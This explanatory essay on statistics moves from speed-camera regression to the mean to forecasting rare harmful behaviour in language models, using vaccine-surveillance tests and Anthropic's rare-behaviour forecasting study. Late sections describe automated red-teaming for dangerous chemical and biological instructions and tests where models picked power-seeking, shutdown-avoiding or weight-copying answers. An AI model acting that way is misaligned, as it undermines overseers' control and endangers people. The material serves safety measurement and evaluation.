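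An appendix by Mountain and Maher did make that allowance, for 216 urban sites with enough data. Maher (2013) summarises the result in *Statistical Advice*, a report for Transport Scotland. Fatal and serious collisions had fallen by 54%, of which 10 percentage points were due to the general trend, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras. So for every 100 collisions in the baseline, the trend alone would have left about 90, and the trend and regression together about 56. The cameras prevented about 10 of those 56, leaving 46. Maher, working from unrounded figures, reports this as a 19% reduction. Allowing for the trend alone would have put the reduction at about 50%.

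The published 42% already allowed for the trend, so the fair comparison is between 19% and 50%, which means the government exaggerated the cameras' benefit by a factor of about 2.6. The campaigning site TheNewspaper.com, in *UK: Government Study Admits Camera Benefits Overstated*, concluded that the exaggeration might have been fivefold, but it compared the cameras' 10 points with the whole fall of 54, including the trend.

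### Averaging a site with others like it

Mountain and Maher used the *empirical Bayes* method, which Hauer set out for road safety in *Observational Before-After Studies in Road Safety*. It averages the site's own count with the count one would expect at similar sites. Let X be the number of accidents at the site during the baseline and μ the number expected there from its traffic, length and junctions. The estimate of the site's true mean is

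m = αμ + (1 − α)X

α = K/(K + μ)

The constant K describes how alike similar sites are. If their true means follow a gamma distribution with mean μ, the variance of those means is μ²/K, and combining that distribution with a Poisson count gives the formula for α. A large K means that similar sites hardly differ, so a high count is probably luck and the estimate moves most of the way to μ. When μ is large, the site's own record is informative and gets most of the weight.

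Maher gives K = 1.92 for injury accidents and uses the example of a stretch of rural road where the model predicts 6.12 accidents in three years, or 2.04 a year. The table shows how the estimate for such a road depends on the length of the baseline, assuming the road has actually had four accidents a year.

| Baseline | Accidents at the site | Expected at similar sites | Weight on similar sites | Estimated true rate per year | Fall expected with no camera |
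|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2.04 | 48% | 3.05 | 24% |
| 3 years | 12 | 6.12 | 24% | 3.53 | 12% |
| 10 years | 40 | 20.4 | 9% | 3.83 | 4% |

The weight depends on the number of years only through the expected number of accidents, so a road with a tenth of the risk would need ten years of data to get the same weight as this one gets from one year. Long baselines can also be out of date. Injury accidents in Scotland were falling by about 3% a year, so a ten-year average would be about 17% above the rate at the end of the period, compared with 5% for a three-year average. An analyst can correct for this with national figures if the site followed the national trend.

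Maher's example had eight accidents in three years, so the estimate is 0.24 × 6.12 + 0.76 × 8 = 7.55. Allowing for the trend and the longer period, 2.19 times as many, or 16.5, would be expected in the eight years after the camera was installed. There were ten, which is a reduction of 39.5%. Using the raw count of eight would have given 43%. The correction is small because this road's record was not far above that of similar roads.

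### Which sites are similar?

The method needs a sensible value for μ, and Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, doubted that the appendix had one. He quotes one analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" Mountain and Maher had derived μ from all classified roads with 30 and 40 mph limits in six counties, adjusting only for traffic, length and minor junctions. But camera sites also had to have a history of speed-related collisions, and local engineers and police had picked them from a longer list of candidates. If such roads are more dangerous than average, μ was too low and the estimate of the fall due to chance was too high. In the three-year example above, raising the expected rate from 2.04 to 3 a year would cut the expected fall from 12% to 4%.

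The 216 sites were also unrepresentative. Two-thirds of the 52 fixed cameras among them were in Staffordshire, where deaths and serious injuries at camera sites had risen by 5%, whereas they fell by 47% at fixed urban sites in the full evaluation.

Allsop therefore looked for evidence that did not need a reference group. Four areas could supply counts of fatal and serious cases for the three years before the baseline period. They had 757 cases in those years. If they had followed the national trend, they would have had about 681 in the baseline period, but they had 910. About a quarter of the baseline count was an excess that would probably have disappeared anyway, although these areas were not a representative sample either.

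He also calculated how much slower traffic at the camera sites should have reduced deaths and serious injuries. These vary roughly with the cube of average speed, and speeds had fallen by about 16% at fixed urban sites, which implies a 41% reduction. At mobile urban sites, the same calculation gives only 10%. Weighing all this, Allsop put the reduction at 35–40% for fixed urban cameras and 15–30% for mobile ones. He estimated that cameras of all types had spared about 1,000 people (range 800 to 1,300) death or serious injury in the year to March 2004. That is well below the published 1,745, but much more than the appendix alone would imply.

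The cleanest way to avoid the problem is to wait between choosing a site and treating it, because accidents during the delay reflect the site's true rate. Maher describes a study of 906 treated sites with a delay of at least six months. Accidents after treatment were 43% lower than in the period used for selection but only 23% lower than during the delay, so they must have fallen by about 26% before the sites were treated.

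Later analysts applied the same idea to old camera data by discarding the years that had led to each site's selection and using earlier ones as the baseline. The transport department's head of statistics called this approach "straightforward and logical", according to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*. The years to discard are hard to identify because records give each camera's installation date but not the years used to select its site. According to Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards in casualty data analysis*, Allsop recommended going back four years, but the London data required five. With that change, London's cameras showed no significant effect. In ten other areas, Maher estimated 15% fewer injury collisions and 25% fewer fatal and serious ones, close to Allsop's results. The cameras therefore probably reduced collisions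 in many places, but by roughly half as much as the trend-adjusted figures suggested.

### Prompts that earlier models failed

Developers of language models also choose test prompts from past failures. OpenAI tests its models on a set drawn from real conversations, which Williams and colleagues call Challenging Prompts. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI explains that it built the set around cases in which existing models did not yet give ideal responses, because models had become too good at its older tests. It warns that error rates on the set "are not representative of average production traffic", and they are far higher. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times the rate at which graders flagged harassment in its real replies (0.063%).

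Such a score might still be useful for forecasting if it rose and fell with the real rate. Williams and colleagues tested this as a rival to deployment simulation. For each category of forbidden content, they took the share x of prompts that a model failed and the rate q observed in its real traffic, and fitted the line

log q = a log x + b

to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation. A slope a of 1 would mean that the real rate changes in proportion to the score. The fit has two unknowns and only three data points, so each line depends heavily on every point.

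| Category | Prompts failed, GPT-5.2 | Prompts failed, GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 6.7% | 53.9 | 110.2 | 2.0 |
| Harassment | 19.0% | 21.0% | 47.6 | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 5.7% | 18.6 | 39.0 | 2.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 1.5 |
| Violence | 9.1% | 16.9% | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% | 3.4% | 6.6 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
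| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.7 | 11.4 | 16 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1 | 4.6 | over 30 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% | 1.3% | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The median error is a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the simulation in the same nine categories and 1.4 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Seven of the nine forecasts are tolerable and two are useless.

### Direction of change

Over three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the Challenging Prompts did so for 7.

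Three of the six misses were in extremism. None of the four models failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Giving no warning is a real weakness, but a different one from giving a false warning. Without extremism, the simulation scored 9 of 10 and the prompts 7 of 10. When the smaller changes are also included, the scores are 17 of 24 and 16 of 24, practically a tie.

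The real changes are also least certain for extremism. In samples of 200,000, GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about four events, and GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 to about two. These counts are too small to be confident that the rate fell.

### A comparison corrected after the fact

In the registered test of forecast rates, the simulation did better than the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Before the team corrected its mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, the simulation had done better in eight (p = 0.006). The correction helped the Challenging Prompts, so there is no reason to suspect the team of favouring its own method. But Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory, because the team made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

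The result is also fragile because sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism account for almost all of the simulation's net advantage. Without non-violent wrongdoing, the same test gives p = 0.09.

In that category, the three earlier models had failed between 8% and 16% of the prompts, while GPT-5.4 failed none, which the Jeffreys estimate counts as half a failure. The published figures imply roughly 300 prompts, and a single failure among them would have raised the forecast from 0.7 to about 1.7 per 100,000. Even a failure rate of 1%, about the highest that is plausible after no failures in 300 prompts, would have given a forecast of only 3 per 100,000. Most of the error therefore comes from extending a line through three points far beyond their range.

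For sexual content, the fitted line gave a forecast of 53.9 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate rose from 88.7 to 110.2. GPT-5.4 had failed more of these prompts than GPT-5.2, which correctly pointed to a rise. The forecast fell instead because, among the three earlier models, those that failed more of the prompts had lower rates in real use, so the fitted line slopes downwards. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downwards.

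### How much selection explains

The failure rates are so high because OpenAI selected hard prompts. Neither its system cards nor Williams and colleagues measure how much regression to the mean contributed to the forecasting errors, so any claim about the size of that contribution is an inference.

Failure rates on selected prompts can regress to the mean, as accident counts at selected junctions do, because a model may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Suppose that out of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 produce a harmful reply half the time and the rest do so once in 200 attempts. Sampling one reply to each prompt gives about 995 failures. If the same model answers those 995 prompts again, it will fail only about 25% of them. A new model with the same failure rates would also fail about 25%, and its developer might mistake the drop from 100% for progress.

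OpenAI largely avoids this mistake because it also runs earlier models on the set and compares the scores. A subtler bias may remain, because the set contains the weak spots of whichever models supplied the failures. A new model with just as many weak spots elsewhere would look safer than it is, and so would one that OpenAI had trained to handle similar conversations. Either could explain why GPT-5.4 failed no prompts for non-violent wrongdoing while its rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. OpenAI called the improvement on the test statistically significant, but the change in the traffic rate was well within sampling noise.

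But if this bias dominated, newer models would nearly always score better, and they did not. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of failed prompts rose in all eight categories with any failures, and from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 it rose in six of the eight. Regression to the mean could therefore explain one bad forecast, but it is a poor explanation for the whole forecasting record. The small number of earlier models and the unstable relation between score and traffic explain more of that record.

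### The case for hard prompts

Williams and colleagues still consider such tests crucial for situations that are very rare in real traffic. A hundred prompts that a model fails 21% of the time provide 21 failures to study. At GPT-5.4's real rate of harassment, a developer would need about 33,000 random replies to collect as many. The difference is larger for rarer and more serious behaviour, which may not appear in a random sample at all.

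A set of hard prompts can also show that something has changed, even if it can't show how often users will encounter the change. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that the new model failed 7.5% of the extremism prompts, while its three predecessors failed none. The new model also scored worse on hate than GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the failures came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

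## Vaccine safety: detecting a rise above an uncertain background rate

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a developer must still decide after release whether this month's count shows that the new model behaves worse than the old one. Vaccine regulators face a similar decision. Every week some people develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, and a few of them will happen to have been vaccinated recently. Regulators count cases among recently vaccinated people week by week and compare the total with the number they would expect from the *background rate*, the rate in earlier years or in people who did not get the vaccine.

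The comparison can detect a rise quickly. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) describes a trial of the method by Davis and colleagues on records from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US monitoring system. They detected a rise in intussusception, a bowel obstruction in infants, after only 2,589 doses of a rotavirus vaccine. They already expected that signal, so the result shows that the method can find a large known risk.

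### Repeated looks at the data

A regulator who tests the data every week has many chances of a false alarm. Ten equally spaced tests, each at the 5% level, give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a two-page note that gave doctors a table of stricter thresholds for examining data more than once.

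Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows any number of looks, but the analyst has to name in advance the increase in risk to test for, such as a doubling. The *maximised* version, MaxSPRT, removes this requirement by using whichever increase fits the data best. If k cases have occurred and the background rate implies μ, the best-fitting relative risk is k/μ, and the test statistic is the log-likelihood ratio

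LLR = k ln(k/μ) − (k − μ)

when k exceeds μ, and zero otherwise. With 10 cases where 4 were expected, it is 10 ln 2.5 − 6, or 3.2. The analyst recalculates it at each look and raises a signal if it exceeds a fixed critical value.

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) explains how to find the critical value by simulation. The analyst generates perhaps a million surveillance periods in which the vaccine has no effect on risk, and records the highest LLR that each period reaches at any look. The critical value is the lowest LLR that no more than 5% of these maximums exceed. Because the simulation includes every planned look, the critical value accounts for repeated testing.

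The analyst also has to decide when surveillance will end. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) sets this limit as a number of expected events. As its title suggests, an analyst may also require a minimum number of cases before any signal counts. This is useful when events are very rare. If the background rate implies 0.01 expected cases, a single case gives an LLR of 3.6, which is higher than the LLR for 10 cases in the example above.

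The test's result then depends on μ, the expected number of cases. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* calculated μ each month by multiplying vaccinated people's days at risk by the background rate, and then by the share of cases that had already reached the database. Without the last factor, slow reporting could have made a dangerous vaccine look safe. But the test treats μ as exact. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* notes that it assumes a background rate "known with certainty".

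### When the history is short

Regulators usually estimate the background rate from past cases, and a rare condition may have very few. Li and Kulldorff (2010), in *A conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test for pharmacovigilance*, point out that without a large historical sample the usual tests are biased, because they don't account for the noise in the expected count.

A short calculation for a single look shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the history contains about c events and that μ new ones would occur if nothing had changed. A test that takes the background rate as exact allows only for the Poisson scatter of the new count. At a nominal one-sided level of 5%, it raises an alarm when the new count exceeds the expected one by 1.645√μ. But the history is noisy too, so the difference between them really has a standard deviation of √(μ + μ²/c), as in the forecast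 of a future count. The true chance of a false alarm is therefore

P(Z > 1.645/√(1 + μ/c))

where Z is a standard normal variable. For a surveillance period with 50 expected events, the formula gives these rates:

| Events in the history | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 500 | 6% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 25 | 17% |
| 10 | 25% |

The normal approximation makes the shortest histories look slightly better than they are. Adding up the Poisson probabilities for a history of 10 events gives about 28%.

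No fixed number of historical events is enough, because the false-alarm rate depends only on the ratio μ/c. As surveillance continues, μ grows and c does not, so the false-alarm rate rises towards 50%. With a chat model, it gets high quickly. If a developer treats a rate estimated from 200,000 turns as exact and tests it against 10 million turns of an equally safe successor, μ/c is 50 and the test will give a false alarm about 41% of the time.

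Li and Kulldorff's remedy is the conditional MaxSPRT. As Suling and Pigeot explain, it holds the numbers of events fixed, c in the history and k under surveillance, and treats the person-time needed to reach each number as random. In effect, the test asks whether the k new cases arrived suspiciously fast, given how long the c old ones took. If T₁ and T₂ are the two exposures and r = (c + k)/(T₁ + T₂) is the rate in both periods combined, the statistic is

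LLR = c ln[(c/T₁)/r] + k ln[(k/T₂)/r]

when the new rate is the higher one. The first term measures how badly the common rate r fits the history, which the ordinary test never checks. Li and Kulldorff found critical values by simulation, and *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) later derived exact ones.

### Two events, then thirty-two

Extremism shows the difference for language models because it had the largest relative change of the twenty behaviours OpenAI tracked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues publish rates, not counts, but their figures correspond to roughly 2 flagged replies in 200,000 for GPT-5.2 and 32 in 700,000 for GPT-5.4. This example assumes that these counts are exact and that the developer compares them once.

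If the old rate of 1 per 100,000 were exact, 700,000 turns would contain 7 events on average. The Poisson probability of 32 or more would then be about 5 × 10⁻¹².

The conditional test for a single comparison starts from the total of 34 events. If both models had the same rate, each event would fall in the older sample with a probability of 200,000/900,000, or 2/9, whatever that rate was. The unknown rate has dropped out, and the question becomes how often at most 2 of the 34 events would fall there:

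(7/9)³⁴ × [1 + 34 × (2/7) + 561 × (2/7)²] ≈ 0.011

The three terms in the brackets stand for none, one and two events in the older sample, and 561 is the number of ways to choose two events out of 34.

The two answers differ by a factor of more than two billion because the first calculation does not allow for the possibility that GPT-5.2's count was low by chance. The combined rate is 3.8 per 100,000, which implies 7.6 expected events in the older sample and 26.4 in the newer one. At that rate, a count of 32 or more in the newer sample would occur about one time in six. A count of 2 or fewer in the older sample would occur about 2% of the time, which is unusual but not extremely so. The log-likelihood ratio likewise falls from 23.6 when the old rate is taken as exact to 3.4 with the conditional formula.

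An interval is more informative than either p-value. The new rate is 4.6 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 39 from the same conditional calculation. Extremism probably became more common, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20% increase to a nearly fortyfold one. More traffic from GPT-5.4 would barely narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only two events in the old data.

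Even a p-value of 0.011 probably overstates the evidence. Anyone who picks out extremism because it rose the most has in effect tested twenty behaviours, and if none of them had changed, the chance of at least one p-value this small could be as high as 20%. The calculation also assumes that events are independent. If eight people each provoked four of the 32 flagged replies, and two people each provoked one of the older ones, the fair comparison would be 8 people with 2, which gives a p-value of 0.6.

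A longer history helps if one believes it is relevant. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 add roughly four extremism events in 400,000 turns. Comparing 6 events in 600,000 turns with 32 in 700,000 gives a p-value of about 0.0001, which remains significant after correction for twenty behaviours. This assumes that the three models shared one rate. Nearly all six events came from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which casts some doubt on that assumption, though with so few events chance could easily have produced the same pattern.

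### Background rates for COVID-19 vaccines

The conditional test allows for noise in the background rate, but not for differences between the people used to measure that rate and the people vaccinated. Before the COVID-19 vaccines came into wide use, nobody knew how serious that problem would be. In *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, Xintong Li, Ostropolets and colleagues (2021) measured the rates of fifteen conditions in 13 databases from eight countries. (Lingling Li, who developed the conditional test, is a different researcher.) The databases covered almost 127 million people between 2017 and 2019, so sampling noise was negligible for all but the rarest conditions.

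The rates still differed between databases. Among women aged 65 to 74, deep vein thrombosis occurred 387 times per 100,000 person-years in a British database and 1,443 times in an American one, a ratio of 3.7. The 95% interval for the British rate was 370 to 404. Another ten years of records would have narrowed that interval without bringing the British rate closer to the American one.

Some of this gap may be real, since the American database covers Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some of it probably comes from differences in recording, because the British database holds general practice records and lacks information on hospital admissions, while the American one holds insurance claims from both general practice and hospitals.

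Whether a vaccine looks dangerous can depend on which database supplies the background rate. Suppose doctors vaccinate 100,000 women in this age group and follow them for 28 days. We would expect 30 cases of thrombosis at the British rate and 111 at the American rate. If 70 occur, that is more than twice the number expected from the British rate but fewer than expected from the American rate.

Age made an even larger difference. In one American database, heart attacks among men rose from 28 per 100,000 person-years at ages 18 to 34 to 1,400 over the age of 85. Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, fell with age, from 78 among boys aged 6 to 17 to 8 among the oldest men. In a population with equal numbers of men aged 18 to 34 and over 85, the overall heart-attack rate would be 714. If the older men were vaccinated first, they would have about twice that rate even if the vaccine were harmless.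 Li and colleagues conclude that analysts need to match groups by age and sex before using such rates.

A background rate from 2017 to 2019 could also be too high or too low for 2021, because the pandemic changed both how ill people were and how readily they went to a doctor.

The background rate also depends on the day chosen to start counting. Li and colleagues started each person's year on 1 January, a date unrelated to anyone's health, whereas follow-up after vaccination starts at an appointment. People who feel ill tend to postpone vaccination, which lowers the rate in the days that follow, but a doctor may also notice and record an existing condition during the visit, which raises it. These effects matter most when follow-up lasts only days or weeks. *Factors Influencing Background Incidence Rate Calculation* (Ostropolets, Li and colleagues, 2022) separately evaluates how sensitive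 background rates are to such choices across an international network of databases.

### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

For a single comparison, the practical rule is to treat the old model's count as subject to chance too. The developer adds the events from both models, works out the old model's share of the total exposure, and calculates how likely it is that the old model would produce so few of the events if both models had the same rate. The table shows how many flagged replies in 700,000 turns of a new model are needed to establish a rise at the one-sided 5% level, when the old sample had 200,000 turns.

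| Events with the old model | Needed if the old rate were exact | Needed by the conditional test | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | – |
| 2 | 13 | 25 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 26 | 40 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 46 | 63 | 1.8 |

In the first row, even eleven flagged replies after a clean record are compatible with no change in the rate. A developer who reads the clean record as a rate of zero will wrongly treat the first flagged reply as proof of deterioration. However, a real doubling of the rate will usually go undetected if the old model produced only two events. Checking every week requires a still higher threshold, which the conditional MaxSPRT supplies, and checking twenty behaviours requires a stricter significance level for each.

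The rule can show that the rate of *flagged* replies has risen, but not whether the model is responsible if the grader has also changed. A new grader that wrongly flagged 3 more harmless replies per 100,000 would add 21 flags to a sample of 700,000, enough to turn 11 flags into 32. Vaccine researchers made a similar mistake. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that in the first tests of the Vaccine Safety Datalink's methods, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its milder successor, the opposite of what trials had found. The recorded rate of seizures had been climbing, most likely because the participating sites had become better at collecting data.

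If a developer has kept its old conversations, it can deal with a changed grader by running the new one over them. This may change the old count, and any earlier test based on that count would then have to be redone. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume that data used in one test stay the same for the next.

Changes in traffic are harder to correct for. Vaccine researchers often avoid the problem by comparing the weeks after a person's vaccination with other weeks in the same person's life. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* found that these self-controlled designs detected real effects fastest in most scenarios, once the analysts had corrected every method for bias. Comparison with historical rates was faster in some others, including seasonal flu vaccination. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and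 systematic error in safety surveillance* reports that, in its H1N1 flu vaccination example, correcting for systematic error made more difference than correcting for repeated looks at the data.

The equivalent for a chat model is to replay the same recent prompts with both models. This also lets the developer lengthen the old model's record. If the rate of 1 per 100,000 is right, replaying two million prompts with GPT-5.2 would produce about twenty extremism events to work from instead of two, although any replay bias that differs between the models would remain.

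## Anthropic's forecasts from the worst prompts in a small test

A test with no harmful replies gives only an upper bound on their rate, and the bound is the same however close the model came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring how likely each prompt was to produce the behaviour. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. From the ten worst prompts in a test of up to 1,000, they forecast how likely the worst of as many as 90,000 prompts would be to produce the behaviour. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. It can also fail badly if the test happens to contain none of the most dangerous kind of prompt.

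### Risk concentrated in a few prompts

The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a single reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. If a model refuses a question about making chlorine gas 998 times out of 1,000 and gives usable instructions twice, the elicitation probability is about 0.2%. A test that samples one reply per prompt would almost certainly record a refusal here, as it would for a prompt that never works.

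The rate of a behaviour is the probability that a prompt elicits it, averaged over all prompts, and a few prompts may account for nearly all of that rate. If one prompt in 10,000 produces harm half the time and the others never do, the rate is 5 per 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. In that case, answering each prompt a hundred times would not help, because the measured rate would still be zero.

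Jones and colleagues therefore ask how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Their method requires a smoother pattern than the one in this example, with slightly risky prompts uncommon, riskier ones rarer still, and no gap between them. The prompts in a small test can then indicate how risky the rarer ones will be.

### From ten scores to a forecast

The method has five steps.

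1. The developer estimates the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts. If the behaviour consists of writing one particular sentence, p follows directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise, the developer has to sample many replies to each prompt, which is expensive when p is small.
2. Each probability becomes a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so any forecast score converts back to a probability below 1.
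3. The developer keeps the ten highest scores and notes what share S of the test prompts scored at least as high as each. For the highest score S is 1/m, and for the tenth it is 10/m.
4. A least-squares fit to these ten points gives the line ln S = aψ + b.
5. The developer extends the line to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, where n is the number of prompts expected after release.

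Setting S = 1/n and solving for the score gives

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions, including the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation scores behave this way. They argue by analogy with the regular way a language model's prediction error falls during training, then check whether the forecasts work.

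For a numerical example, suppose that the ten worst of 1,000 test prompts lie exactly on a line, with elicitation probabilities from 10^(−6) for the tenth to 10^(−4) for the highest. The scores at the two ends are −2.63 and −2.22, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 prompts,

Q = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41

which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. There is also a quicker way to get this answer. On such a line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Here it falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, so it will be 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000, and 10^(−1.78) is 1.7%.

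The forecast depends heavily on the line. If the line had reached only 10^(−5) at one prompt in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.03%, about fifty times lower. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance differences between test sets affect their forecasts, because only ten prompts determine each line.

### Three quantities to forecast

The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, for which the forecast in the example is 1.7%.

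The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the developer reads the line in the other direction, from the threshold to the share of prompts above it. In the example, about one prompt in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%.

The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n prompts once:

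1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues calculate the aggregate risk by drawing prompts at random. They take most of the prompts' probabilities from the test and the highest ones from the fitted line. In the example, the risk is about 12% for 100,000 prompts and 73% for a million. It can therefore be high even when no single prompt is very likely to succeed, as the team also found in its experiments.

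The example also shows that the average over a small test is a poor guide to the overall rate. The 1,000 test prompts have an average elicitation probability of 0.017 per 100,000, but the fitted line implies a rate of 0.13 per 100,000, about eight times as high. Prompts rarer than one in 1,000 account for 92% of the expected harm. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 300 per 100,000 for 1,000 clean replies. The far lower figure from the fitted line depends on an assumed shape for the unobserved part of the tail.

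### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

For the main experiments, Anthropic used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful to write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The team measured how likely each prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or either of their base models write a specific sentence containing harmful information. It then split the prompts into small test sets and into deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

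The team compared its method with a log-normal forecast, which treats the scores of all prompts as normally distributed. This forecast estimates the scores' mean and standard deviation from the whole test, then uses them to calculate the expected maximum. It therefore extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the worst ones.

Jones and colleagues report average errors in powers of ten. The table shows these as the factor by which forecasts were typically off, and includes a further experiment on misaligned actions.

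| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions, worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous instructions, behaviour frequency | 6.3 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous instructions, aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 1.14 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 | 13,000 |

The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 47, yet 72% were within a factor of ten, so the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Many of these misses have no practical importance. The probability of a specific sentence can be extremely small, and the team's plots extend down to 10^(−40). Mistaking 10^(−30) for 10^(−34) would not affect any decision. In absolute terms, the average error was less than 0.02.

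Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a better figure, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. That figure covers only forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Each subject had only 100,000 prompts, enough for one such split per model and subject, so the figure is based on at most 76 forecasts.

The results for behaviour frequency are more impressive, because the team made these forecasts only when no test prompt had crossed the threshold. To get higher probabilities, it measured the chance of a key word given the sentence up to that point. The typical error of 6.3 is large, but a count of zero would not have given any estimate. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the error to 2.4, so much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in each set. A developer with only one test set can't reduce the error this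 way.

A model can give the same dangerous information in many different sentences, so the team also sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for the key word. The team sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 when very few prompts had succeeded. The forecasts of worst-query risk were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would also be the highest in deployment. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases. This figure does not account for false alarms.

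### Misaligned actions and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also tested whether a system prompt could lead a model to choose harmful actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The team used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights or important information elsewhere. A system prompt's elicitation probability for a question was the chance that the model would choose the misaligned answer.

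The forecast from the worst prompts had an average absolute error of 0.05 in worst-query risk, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal forecast. Anthropic's summary gives these figures, but they include questions for which at least one system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On the other questions, where a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller advantage. When the team averaged the probabilities over sets of ten questions, the log-normal forecast had the smaller absolute error. The team cautions that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

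The forecasts can also help with automated red-teaming, in which one model writes prompts to make another misbehave. With a fixed budget, a red-teamer can generate many prompts with a cheaper model or fewer with a better one. Jones and colleagues forecast whether Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet would find the prompt with the highest elicitation probability. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time. This is useful for allocating a budget, but deciding whether a model is safe to release is a much harder task.

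### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

The forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous instructions were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare this with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. The bias is larger than this comparison suggests. The method estimates the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and the highest of n prompts exceeds that score 63% of the time, so a perfect estimate would have been too low that often.

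Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, trace the error to several sources:

forecast − highest actual score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The *rank term* is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. The highest-scoring of 1,000 test prompts could be a one-in-300 prompt or a one-in-5,000 prompt, but the fit treats its rarity as known. The direction of the regression adds to the problem. Jones and colleagues fit rarity as a function of score and then solve for the score. Unless the ten points lie exactly on a line, the predicted score rises faster with rarity than it would if they regressed score on rarity, and the gap widens with further extrapolation.

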